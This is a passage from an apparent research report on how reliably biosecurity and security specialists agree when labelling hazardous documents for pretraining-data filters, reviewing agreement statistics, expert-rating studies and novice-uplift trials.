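Alpha can treat labels as unordered categories, ranked grades or numerical scores, and the choice can change the result a lot. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example in which five people read newspaper articles and rated a political candidate's apparent chances on a four-point scale. Treating the four points as unordered categories gave an alpha of 0.48, while treating them as ranks gave 0.76, because most disagreements were only one point apart.

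Those five people supplied 159 of a possible 200 ratings. Alpha handles these gaps by comparing whatever pairs of labels each document has and leaving out documents with only one label. This is convenient if toxin specialists don't read the virology documents. However, the calculation doesn't account for why a label is missing, so alpha will be too high if specialists skip the documents they find hardest.

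The intraclass correlation is used for numerical scores. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between documents, rather than from differences between labellers or from error. One version measures consistency (whether labellers' scores rise and fall together), and another measures absolute agreement (whether they give the same scores). If one specialist scores four documents 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, consistency is perfect but absolute agreement is only 0.77. As *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains, consistency is enough for ranking items, but a fixed cut-off requires absolute agreement. Under a rule to remove any document scored 4 or above, the first specialist would remove one document and the second would remove two.

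An intraclass correlation can also measure the reliability of either one labeller's scores or a panel's average, and the average is usually much more reliable. For ratings of emotional speech, *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* reports 0.751 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average. The single-rater figure is the relevant one for a developer that plans to have one specialist read each document.

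| Kind of label | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Yes or no, two labellers | Kappa or alpha |
| Ordered grades, two labellers | Weighted kappa, or alpha for ranks |
| Numerical scores | Intraclass correlation, or alpha for numerical scores |
| Any of these with labels missing | Alpha |

### Where the 0.67 and 0.80 thresholds come from

By convention, an alpha of 0.80 or more counts as reliable, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions. In *SciHazard*, the experts' ratings of executability were reliable by this standard (0.811), those of net-new risk supported only tentative conclusions (0.768), and those of overall harm fell below both thresholds (0.568).

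The thresholds come from Klaus Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts for social research. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), trace the 0.80 threshold to a remark in the book that correlations between two hand-coded variables tend to be statistically insignificant when reliability is lower. That was a sensible concern for researchers looking for correlations, but it has little to do with training a filter. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff proposed 0.67 very cautiously and later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". Many medical researchers use a more generous scale, on which anything from 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial" agreement, including scores such as 0.65 that would be unacceptable under Krippendorff's thresholds.

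Small differences in method can also decide whether a score reaches the 0.67 threshold. Di Eugenio and Glass give an example in which the same labels score 0.672 or 0.663, depending on how one calculates chance agreement. Sharma and colleagues compared repeated runs of GPT-4.1 on biology preprints and counted eight of their 17 criteria as reaching 0.67, including weaponization, which scored 0.668.

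A small sample also makes alpha uncertain. The alpha of 0.76 for the newspaper ratings came from 40 articles, and Hayes and Krippendorff put its 95% confidence interval at 0.71 to 0.81. A panel that labels 40 documents and reports 0.81 has not shown that its alpha would stay above 0.80 on the next 40. Publishing the interval and choosing the minimum acceptable alpha according to how much harm a wrong label would do would be more useful.

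### The choice of documents changes the score

A project can raise or lower its agreement figures by choosing different documents. Suppose two specialists label 100 borderline documents. Both flag 30, each flags 20 that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining 30, so they agree on 60%. If the project then adds documents so obvious that the specialists agree on all of them, that percentage rises.

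| Documents in the sample | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 100 borderline | 60% | 0.20 |
| The same 100, plus 900 obviously harmless | 96% | 0.58 |
| The same 100, plus 100 obviously harmless and 100 obviously hazardous | 87% | 0.73 |

Each specialist's labels for the borderline documents were the same each time. Adding more harmless pages would push percent agreement arbitrarily close to 100%, but kappa would not rise above 0.60, because each specialist flagged 50 documents and the other agreed on only 30 of them. Adding obvious hazards would remove that limit, because both specialists would flag them.

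Hayes and Krippendorff recommend measuring agreement on a random sample of the material that the project will label. This is good advice in general, but it requires a very large sample when hazards are rare. Krippendorff's rule of thumb, as Artstein and Poesio report it, is that each category should be common enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. If each specialist flags 2% of documents, two specialists would both flag the same document by chance only once in 2,500, so the sample would need 12,500 documents, which few panels could read. A more practical plan is to draw separate samples of obvious and borderline documents and publish the agreement for each.

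### Random inconsistency and steady strictness

In the example with rare hazards, each specialist flagged 10 documents that the other cleared. Suppose instead that the first specialist flagged all 20 of the disputed documents. Percent agreement is still 98%, and kappa and alpha are both still about 0.49. But the two specialists may now rank the documents in the same order and differ only in how hazardous a document must be before they flag it, which the developer could settle with one decision about the threshold. No change of threshold would reconcile the specialists in the original example, because each flagged documents that the other cleared.

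Counting how often each labeller says "hazardous" will usually show whether one is consistently stricter than the other. Here one labeller says it 30 times and the other 10, whereas each said it 20 times in the original example. For numerical scores, Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both the consistency and absolute agreement versions of the measure. If consistency is higher than absolute agreement, at least one labeller is scoring systematically higher or lower than the others.

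Kappa can mislead when labellers differ in strictness, because the difference lowers the agreement expected by chance and so raises kappa. Di Eugenio and Glass give two examples with 65% agreement. Kappa is 0.27 when the labellers use each label about equally often, but 0.42 when one of them uses a label 75 times and the other 40 times. A version of kappa that pools the labels, as alpha does, is 0.27 in both examples. This is a good reason to prefer alpha when the question is whether another panel would produce the same labels.

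Equal counts don't prove that the disagreements are random, because one specialist may always worry more about toxins and the other about viruses. To check, the project can ask both to label some of the same documents again a few weeks later. Specialists who often contradict their earlier labels are inconsistent, while those who repeat them have a stable difference of opinion. *Consistency is Key* (2023) argues for this check and notes that language researchers rarely, if ever, report it.

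Random and systematic labelling errors affect a classifier differently. Reidsma and Carletta created artificial data with known correct labels, added errors, and trained a small neural network on the result. Random errors had little effect on what the network learned, and its true accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy because the test labels also contained errors. When the simulated labeller overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Its measured accuracy could then be too high, because the test labels had the same bias. If the pattern to be learned was weak, this happened even with kappa above 0.8. A filter trained on an overly strict specialist's labels could likewise look accurate when tested against more of that specialist's labels, although statistical models of individual labellers can correct some of the bias.

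### Why agreement does not make a label correct

Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes three properties that people often conflate under the word "reliability". Labels are stable if the same person gives them again, replicable if other people give them independently, and accurate if they match a trusted standard. The repeated model runs in Sharma and colleagues' study tested only stability. Agreement between specialists measures replicability. Testing accuracy requires a trusted standard, which hazard labelling mostly lacks.

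Two specialists who flagged every document that names a dangerous pathogen would have a kappa of 1, but they would remove histories of vaccination and keep any workable protocol that avoids the name. The number of disagreements does give a minimum number of errors. If each document has one correct label under the rubric, the 20 disputed documents in the first example have 20 wrong labels, while the 980 agreed documents could have none or hundreds.

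Krippendorff advises using labellers whose qualifications are common enough that others could replace them, which is hard in a field with so few specialists.

Agreement is more convincing when it comes from people with different leanings. Artstein and Poesio compare it to advice from two stock analysts, an optimist and a pessimist, who seldom agree but deserve more trust when they do. Similarly, a hazard label deserves more trust when a specialist who rarely flags anything also gives it. Recruiting both strict and lenient specialists will probably lower a project's alpha, but it should make the labels they agree on more trustworthy.

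## How often do biosecurity and security specialists agree?

In the five closest published studies, specialists independently judged the hazard or severity of research projects, software flaws or language models' behaviour. Their agreement ranged from little better than chance to alphas above 0.8. None of the specialists labelled documents for a pretraining filter, so every figure below is indirect evidence of how a labelling panel would perform.

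### Biosecurity reviewers and four student projects

*Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) reports how 18 experienced DURC reviewers and 49 synthetic biology students assessed four real projects from iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams engineer organisms. One team used insects to carry protective viruses to crops, another worked on building proteins from unusual amino acids, a third strengthened a fungus that kills cockroaches, and a fourth made bacteria produce psilocybin, a psychedelic drug, to lower the cost of medical research.

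Eight to 11 experts and 27 to 30 students assessed each project. They read a four- to eight-page packet condensed from the team's safety form and answered questions, adapted from US government guidance, about possible harms and benefits. They then rated the project's overall DURC risk from 1 ("very low") to 5 ("very high").

For two projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five grades. The spread was so wide that the average ratings of three projects were statistically indistinguishable. Only the cockroach fungus project differed clearly, with the lowest average, 1.60 among the experts. But iGEM considers that project a near miss and added new policies on such work in 2019. The packets did not mention this. iGEM may have been reacting to the team's failure to address dual use as much as to the danger, so its response doesn't prove that the experts were wrong.

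Greene and colleagues also listed eight precautions, from extra training to stopping the project, and asked which ones each team should adopt. Two experts picked at random agreed on about five of the eight, or 60%. They agreed 81% of the time on whether to modify or stop a project, largely because experts seldom recommended either. On the other six precautions they agreed 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected if both had answered by tossing a coin. Experts sometimes disagreed about whether a project should continue at all. Of the 8 who assessed the insect project, 2 would have stopped it.

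The experts disagreed more about the field as a whole. They were given the government's definition of DURC, but their estimates of the share of current synthetic biology research with DURC potential ranged from 3% to 100%. Their average of 46% was close to the students' 48%, but the experts' estimates varied more.

The team had expected experts to agree with one another on project ratings more than students did, because experts share a body of knowledge, but it found no sign of this. With about ten experts per project, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, but the experts were clearly far from consensus. They were also no more confident in their ratings than students were. On average, experts rated the projects about 0.6 points less risky than students did. Much of that gap came from the psilocybin project, possibly because the groups disagreed about whether making illegal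 drugs counts as dual use.

Guided reflection did not change the students' average rating. They rated each project once after reading the packet and again after working through the government's questions. The experts rated only once, at the end. Because the test compared averages, it can't show whether individual students' ratings moved closer together or further apart.

Greene and colleagues give three reasons why their study may overstate disagreement in real reviews:

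- Reviewers normally discuss a project in a group, and these reviewers worked alone.
- Real reviewers can ask the researchers for more information, and several participants wrote that they lacked it.
- iGEM's rules exclude the most dangerous work, and the team chose projects that had already raised concern. Few were likely to be obviously safe or obviously dangerous.

The team merged four possible answers about each precaution into a yes or no. This may have hidden disagreement, because an expert who would "seriously consider" a precaution counted as agreeing with one who thought it essential.

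The first two reasons are little reassurance to a developer labelling documents, because specialists who label independently can't pool what they know, and nobody can ask whoever wrote an old web page what a paragraph meant. Whether the third is reassuring depends on which documents the developer sends to the specialists. If a classifier has already dealt with the easy ones, the rest will be much like Greene and colleagues' projects.

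### Security analysts and a standard severity scale

Computer security has a standard scale for the severity of software flaws, which should make agreement easier. Under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw, such as whether an attack needs a victim to do something. A formula converts the answers into a score from 0 to 10, and each score falls into a severity category from "none" to "critical".

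*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who were using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to assess security flaws. Each participant scored four of eight flaws from written descriptions. The study focused on three of the eight questions that experienced users had named as troublesome.

Users disagreed most about "Scope", which asks whether a flaw affects anything beyond the security boundary of the component that contains it. For each of the five flaws the team analysed on this question, about 60% of users gave one answer and 40% the other. At that split, two users picked at random would agree 52% of the time. On the question about the victim's involvement, users split 58% to 42% for one kind of attack through a website, but 76% to 24% for a closely related kind. The official documentation gives the answer for both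 kinds, but about 30% of the users had never read it.

Nine months later, 59 of the users rescored two of the same flaws, along with two new ones. Of these users, 68% put at least one flaw in a different severity category the second time. Of the 118 individual scores, 51 changed category. Some of the disagreement between users therefore probably comes from individuals scoring inconsistently rather than from settled differences of opinion. Users with more years of CVSS experience weren't more accurate when judged against the official documentation.

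These results probably make CVSS look worse than it is in daily use, because the team looked for questions that cause disagreement and because colleagues often check each other's scores at work. CVSS also differs from a hazard label because it rates the severity of a flaw, whereas a filter has to judge how much a text about the flaw would help an attacker. An accurate report of a critical flaw may contain very little that an attacker could use.

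### Grading how close a demonstration is to an attack

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) used a scale much closer to a hazard label. It tests how language models handle security requests and is built from 430 vulnerable programs. Three security experts, with an average of more than five years' practical experience, read a description of each flaw. They imagined a minimal proof of concept, which is code that only demonstrates the flaw, and graded how much more work it would take to turn it into an attack.

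Grade 1 code only proves that the flaw exists, and an attacker would still need major new research. Grade 2 code gives an attacker a limited foothold. Grade 3 code gives a clearly dangerous capability that still needs some engineering, and grade 4 code is usable in an attack with trivial changes. The guidelines included worked examples and a tie-breaker, which was to ask what kind of practitioner could do the remaining work.

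Alpha was 0.615, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.560 to 0.665, so even the top of the interval is just below the conventional minimum of 0.67. Pairs of experts gave the same grade 52.5% of the time and were within one grade of each other 86.8% of the time.

For a filter, agreement on whether to keep or remove a document matters most. Saebo and colleagues drew their main line between grades 2 and 3, and pairs of experts fell on the same side of it 82.4% of the time, compared with 52.5% agreement on the full four-grade scale. However, chance agreement is more likely with two options than with four. In the final labels, 157 tasks fell below the line and 273 above it. If each expert used the two sides in those proportions, chance alone would produce about 54% agreement, and kappa would be about 0.62. The experts were therefore not much more consistent on the two-way decision than on the four-grade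 scale, despite the higher raw agreement.

The labelling tool may also have raised the agreement figures. Experts could ask it for a language model's grade and reasoning, and two experts who both asked would have seen the same suggestion. The team logged these requests but does not report agreement separately for grades given without help. Experts could also answer "uncertain", but they did so for only 24 of 1,290 grades, too few to affect the figures much.

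### Did the grades predict successful attacks?

Saebo and colleagues then checked whether the grades were right, which is rare in this field. They had two AI agents, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro, try to build working attacks in an isolated environment for 76 of the tasks. The agents attempted each task with and without a working proof of concept. If the grades are accurate, proofs of concept with higher grades should help the agents more.

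| Grade of the proof of concept | Tasks | DeepSeek successes, without and with it | MiMo successes, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 14 and 17 | 11 and 18 |
| 4 | 27 | 15 and 26 | 21 and 26 |

Both agents also used far less computation when they had a proof of concept of grade 3 or 4. The team reports a jump in usefulness between grades 2 and 3, which supports drawing the line there. The evidence for separating grades 3 and 4 is weaker. DeepSeek gained much more from grade 4 proofs than from grade 3 ones, but MiMo gained slightly more from grade 3, partly because it could already attack most of the grade 4 targets without help.

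This test is still better evidence of accuracy than any agreement score. But it could only include tasks where software could confirm success, and an AI agent may get stuck in different places from a human attacker. It also used the panel's combined grades (the majority grade or, if there was none, a rounded average), so it can't show which expert was right when the three disagreed.

### Specialists grading language models' answers

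*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement. It presents a framework for comparing the dangerous capabilities of language models. Three experts in chemical and biological safety independently scored 50 conversations and 50 single answers without knowing which model had produced them. In each conversation, an automated attacker tried for five rounds to get hazardous help from a model, and the experts scored how well the model resisted. For the single answers, they scored how much usable harmful content the model had supplied. Both scores were out of 100, with four parts worth 25 points each.

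Alpha was 0.80 for the conversations and 0.82 for the answers. These figures are imprecise because there were only 50 items of each kind, and the lower bounds of their confidence intervals are 0.68 and 0.69. When the experts gave an overall verdict instead of a score, kappa was 0.71 for the conversations and 0.68 for the answers.

One expert consistently gave lower scores than the other two, averaging 36.3 on the answers compared with 46.1 and 43.7. Jin and colleagues describe this expert as stricter, which is fair for the conversations, where a low score means a weak defence. On the harm scale, a low score means that the expert saw less danger, so a filter trained on this expert's labels would remove less than one trained on the others'. The same expert never used the top of the harm scale. When the team stretched those scores to cover the full range, the intraclass correlation rose from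 0.853 to 0.907, so part of the disagreement was about how the experts used the scale.

The experts agreed least about "innovation" (alpha = 0.535), the part of the harm score that covers how far an answer goes beyond what is publicly documented. They ranked the answers in a similar order, but one expert gave an average of 9.8 points out of 25, while the other two gave 4.4 and 4.1.

The *SciHazard* experts also agreed somewhat less about how much an answer adds to what is easy to find than about how complete its instructions are. This is a problem for filtering web pages because nearly everything in a web corpus is already public, so the case for removing a page depends heavily on how hard it would be to find or assemble the same information elsewhere.

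*SciHazard* also reports an alpha of 0.832 for a composite score, far above the figure for a single overall grade. The composite is the sum of an expert's two narrower ratings, multiplied by a severity level already attached to the question. All three experts' composites share that severity level, which raises their agreement regardless of the experts' own ratings and makes the comparison unduly favourable to the composite. Every item also went through two rounds of review, and *SciHazard* does not state whether the agreement figures come from before or after them.

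In Jin and colleagues' data, GPT-4o-mini scored the same answers as the experts and ranked them in a roughly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.63 against the experts' average. But its harm scores were 18.4 points higher on average. A developer who applied a removal threshold chosen by experts to the model's scores would remove far more than the experts intended.

### The results side by side

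| Study | Specialists | What they rated | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greene and colleagues | 8–11 per project, 18 in all | DURC risk of four student biology projects | 1–5 | Ratings of two projects spanned four grades |
| Greene and colleagues | The same reviewers | Eight precautions for each project | Yes or no | 60% between pairs |
| Wunder and colleagues | 97 or 99 per flaw, 196 in all | "Scope" of five software flaws | Two options | Split of about 60% to 40% on each flaw |
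| Saebo and colleagues | 3 | Imagined proofs of concept for 430 flaws | 1–4 | Alpha 0.615, same grade 52.5%, same side of the line 82.4% |
| Jin and colleagues | 3 | Models' defences in 50 conversations | 0–100 | Alpha 0.80 |
| Jin and colleagues | The same 3 | Harm in 50 model answers | 0–100 | Alpha 0.82 |
| *SciHazard* | 3 per answer | Completeness of instructions in 173 model answers | 1–4 | Alpha 0.811 |
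| *SciHazard* | 3 per answer | What the same answers add to public knowledge | 1–4 | Alpha 0.768 |
| *SciHazard* | 3 per answer | Overall harm of the same answers | 1–5 | Alpha 0.568 |

Security analysts did little better than chance on Scope, as did biosecurity reviewers on most precautions, so the table should not be read as a ranking of fields. Specialists in both fields have also done much better with other scales, as the FUSE experts did here and the security specialists did when grading the severity of web attacks.

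### Why the figures differ

The studies differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate a cause. Comparisons within a single study are more informative.

The clearest example is the gap in agreement between *SciHazard*'s three scales, which the same experts applied to the same answers. *SciHazard* relied even more on concrete rules when it graded the severity of its questions. Graders found the official control category for the substance or technique, chose one of four levels for the questioner's intent, and read the severity off a grid. On a sample of 360 questions, the combined vote of three language models matched the human experts' grade 91.4% of the time and was never more than one grade away. This suggests that the rules left little to interpretation, though it doesn't show how often experts agree with each other. The labels can also be no better than the official lists, which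 don't determine a question's tier in *BioTIER*.

Agreement also depends on the choice of items, because experts agree more easily when many of the items are far apart in how safe they are. Greene and colleagues picked projects that were neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous, and Wunder and colleagues picked questions with a reputation for causing disputes. The FUSE conversations were more varied. GPT-4o-mini classified 31 of the 50 as safe, 11 as borderline and 8 as unsafe.

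Some of the variation in agreement scores comes from how they are calculated. Wunder and colleagues asked users whether an attacker could exploit a flaw over a network, from a neighbouring network or only on the machine itself. About 60% chose the most popular answer for each of two flaws, one in Adobe Acrobat and one that let attackers intercept traffic, but the agreement coefficient was 0.21 for the first and 0.75 for the second. The coefficient treats the answers as ordered and penalises adjacent answers less, and the two most popular answers for the second flaw were adjacent. FUSE and CyberDualEval also use measures that give credit for labels that are close but not identical. This is sensible for graded scales, but it hides how often such labels fall on opposite sides of the removal threshold.

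The studies with three raters per item report more agreement than the two that recruited widely. Three people chosen and briefed by one team probably have more in common than 18 reviewers from different institutions or 196 strangers from mailing lists and web forums. The evidence that this explains the difference is only suggestive, because the larger studies also used harder items. If it does, alpha within a small panel will overstate how well a second panel would reproduce the labels, which is what a developer would most like to know.

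### What is known about full documents

Almost nothing. There still appears to be no published agreement figure for biosecurity or security specialists labelling whole documents for a pretraining filter.

Greene and colleagues' packets are the closest to documents in length. But the reviewers judged the project a packet described, whereas a document labeller has to judge what a reader could do with the text. A vague summary of an alarming experiment might deserve a high rating as a project and a low one as a document. The other studies used short descriptions of flaws, or model outputs shown with the question that prompted them. A journal article has no accompanying question, and its only hazardous paragraph may be many pages in.

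Agreement may also vary with the kind of document. O'Brien and colleagues compared a stricter and a looser version of their filter and found that the two mostly agreed on scientific sources but often disagreed on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Human specialists, unlike these programs, might find the posts easy to label. Even so, agreement rates measured only on journal articles might not hold for the rest of the web.

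Suppose kappa on real documents were 0.62, as estimated above for the CyberDualEval experts' judgments about the risk line. If two specialists each flagged 20 documents in 1,000, they would have only about 12 or 13 flagged documents in common. The true kappa could be higher or lower, and these five studies don't show which.

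## Why do specialists judge the same text differently?

Two specialists may label a document differently because one of them misread it, because they imagined different attackers, or because they agree about the danger but not about how much of it to accept. The conflicting labels look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on labelling and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. They trace bad labels to five sources:

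- labellers who don't follow the instructions
- instructions that leave the answer open
- items that contain too little information
- judgments that depend on personal values or assumptions
- labellers who are the wrong people for the task

Managers often blame low agreement on careless labelling. Harvey and colleagues cite cases in which managers refused to pay large groups of labellers, although disagreement on that scale more likely came from problems with the instructions or the items.

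The category "values or assumptions" is too broad for hazard labels because it groups together views that a project handles differently. A project can write down which attacker it has in mind and test a belief about which laboratory step is hard, but it can't write down or test a view about how much risk is acceptable.

### One document, two careful labels

A university laboratory might post a troubleshooting guide on its website that covers the usual reasons cultures for growing a family of animal viruses fail, and how to rescue them. Nothing in it would make a virus more dangerous, and most of it is in textbooks.

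A virologist labels the guide hazardous because they are thinking of one person with a small budget and nobody to ask, who would probably give up after the third culture died. The guide gives that person the help they would otherwise need from an experienced colleague. A threat analyst labels the same guide harmless because they are thinking of an organised group that has already recruited a trained biologist. That group can already keep cultures alive but still needs to get hold of a pathogen, which the guide doesn't help with.

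The difference can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that everything else in an attack has a 5% chance of going right. If the guide raises the lone novice's chance of growing the virus from 10% to 40%, the chance of a successful attack rises from 0.5% to 2%. If it raises the group's chance of growing the virus from 90% to 92%, the chance of a successful attack rises only from 4.5% to 4.6%. The group is still more dangerous, but the guide adds 15 times as much to the novice's chance of success as to the group's.

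The two specialists would probably swap labels on a dense research paper about why a virus infects one species and not another, because the novice couldn't use it but the group's biologist might. So neither specialist is simply stricter than the other.

Stating in the rubric which kind of attacker to assume should remove much of this disagreement, though the evidence is thin. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates yearly deaths from epidemics started by "lone wolf" attackers. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) reviewed the report and gave similar median estimates, all with high uncertainty. But they were responding to the report's estimate, which may have made theirs more alike. Nobody appears to have published a direct test in which the same specialists label the same documents twice, with a different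 attacker specified each time.

Greene and colleagues suggest giving reviewers background on possible attackers, such as how many people have the relevant skills. They also want rubrics to make reviewers state what could be harmed and how, because a risk score doesn't show whether a reviewer was worried about an accidental leak or a deliberate attack.

Specialists who agree on the attacker may still disagree about which steps are hard. Suppose the analyst accepts the lone novice but puts that person's chance of succeeding at everything else at 0.1% rather than 5%. The guide then adds 0.03 percentage points to the chance of a successful attack instead of 1.5.

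### Is laboratory inexperience a strong barrier?

Much of that disagreement concerns tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to write down. In October 2026, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the need for it protects the public less than many people assume. They group laboratory skills by learning time. Basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. Running a whole procedure, or recognising common failures, takes weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing undocumented failures takes years.

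Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgment is a real barrier, but they claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, which many people already have. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, some 7,500 students enter the iGEM competition each year, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. These examples show that people can learn the skills, but most of those people had teachers. Jia and colleagues themselves estimate that working without supervision turns days of learning into weeks.

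In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested what novices can do without teachers. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training but no technical instruction. Their tasks together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Half of the participants had only the internet, and the other half also had leading language models with their safety classifiers switched off.

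Only 5.2% of people with language models and 6.6% of those without finished all three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models may have helped with cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, but this difference fell just short of significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but only weak evidence that the models had no effect, because so few people finished the core tasks that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

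Both sides can find support in the trial. More than nine in ten novices failed to complete the core tasks, even with the equipment and materials provided and the DNA work simplified, so inexperience was clearly a barrier. But over half of the internet-only group mastered cell culture, which the organisers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. The DNA and virus tasks were harder than expected. The trial can't settle the dispute with Jia and colleagues, because constructing a virus from its sequence may not be the simplest route they have in mind.

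Language models made a much larger difference to work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had no language models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

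The two results are compatible, because someone can find the right answer to a written problem and still contaminate a culture. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading. If so, removing texts about design and planning from training data may reduce risk more than removing texts about technique. However, both studies used models that are long outdated, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

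The evidence on how to label the troubleshooting guide is mixed. Models seemed to help most with cell culture, which supports the virologist's label, but most novices could manage that task without them, which supports the analyst's.

### What experts predicted

Specialists' beliefs about novices can be badly wrong. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the laboratory trial's main result before it was known.

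| Median forecast of the share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, but the result is still a reason not to assume that technical experts know where a novice would get stuck.

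Parry and colleagues also asked how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, but the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. *Assessing the bioweapons threat* (Boddie, 2015) had found a similar diversity of opinion about biological attacks a decade earlier. We would expect forecasts to vary this widely if experts imagine different attackers. But the variation could have other causes, since the question covered accidents as well as attacks, and people find very small probabilities hard to estimate.

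After the forecasters learned the trial's result and saw one another's forecasts, the range of their forecasts narrowed notably. They received both at once, so nobody can tell how much of the narrowing came from learning the result and how much from moving towards the group. Facts about the laboratory probably can't remove all of the disagreement. Even among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, the middle half of the outbreak forecasts originally ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than 70-fold difference.

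*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), an earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. When asked to assume that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a flu virus, the median expert raised this only to 1.25%. The experts presumably thought that few people would want to cause an epidemic, or that other obstacles would remain. Specialists may also disagree on these two points, and therefore on how much a how-to document matters.

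Most of the same experts thought that no language model would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. A specialist who underestimates what a model can piece together from scattered papers will tend to clear too many of those papers when labelling.

### Does it matter that a text is already public?

Specialists disagree about how much it matters that nearly every document in a web corpus is public. Some argue that removing a page achieves little because anyone can look it up. Others reply that a novice may not find the page, recognise that it matters or know how to combine it with others.

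The evidence on novices supports both positions, depending on the task. Most of the internet-only group learned cell culture from public sources. But on Zhang and colleagues' written problems, novices who could search the web freely were only about a quarter as accurate as those who also had language models. Part of that gap comes from the models' ability to reason through a problem as well as recall facts, so the gap overstates the value of having the information in one place.

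Specialists who label pages for a training-data filter may also judge them against different baselines, which is easy to miss when reading one page at a time. Suppose ten websites carry nearly the same protocol. A labeller who asks what each page adds to the other nine will clear all ten, and the model will learn the protocol. Another labeller may flag all ten after asking what the model would know without any of them. Neither has made a factual mistake, so the rubric should specify which question to answer.

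### Gaps in the rubric and gaps in the document

Even when a rule's subject is clear, people can disagree about what the rule covers before they consider risk. This may have happened when Greene and colleagues' participants rated the psilocybin project. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) give the example of a policy against "offensive language" that doesn't specify whether quoting such language in a lesson breaks it. A hazard rubric has the same gap if it lists a weapons programme as a topic but doesn't mention histories of that programme.

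Sometimes the rubric is clear but the document is incomplete. A web page may describe a procedure but lack the figure or supplementary file with the details needed to use it. A cautious specialist assumes that the missing material supplies those details, while another judges only what is on the page. People also fill gaps without noticing. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), a psychiatrist rating language models' answers to imaginary patients explained that the right answer depends on who receives it, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

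### When experts hold rival standards

Jafari and colleagues' study is the most detailed evidence that experts can disagree because they have different standards. It comes from mental health, so it bears on hazard labels only by analogy. After a 90-minute calibration session, three certified psychiatrists independently rated 360 answers that four language models had given to invented messages about mental health. The ratings ran from 1 to 5 on each of eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm.

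Agreement among the psychiatrists was very low. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the quality being rated, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. They also disagreed more about answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about answers on attention-deficit disorder, so agreement was worse where mistakes could do more harm.

The lowest correlation was for "boundaries", which covers how clearly an answer marks the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Expert A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterwards, C described giving high marks only when an answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

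Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three psychiatrists each had a different, coherent clinical philosophy. Expert A prioritized avoiding direct harm, Expert B cared most about whether a person would seek help, and Expert C stressed cultural context. The team doubts that more calibration would have helped, and argues that averaging the three scores produces a standard that none of the experts holds.

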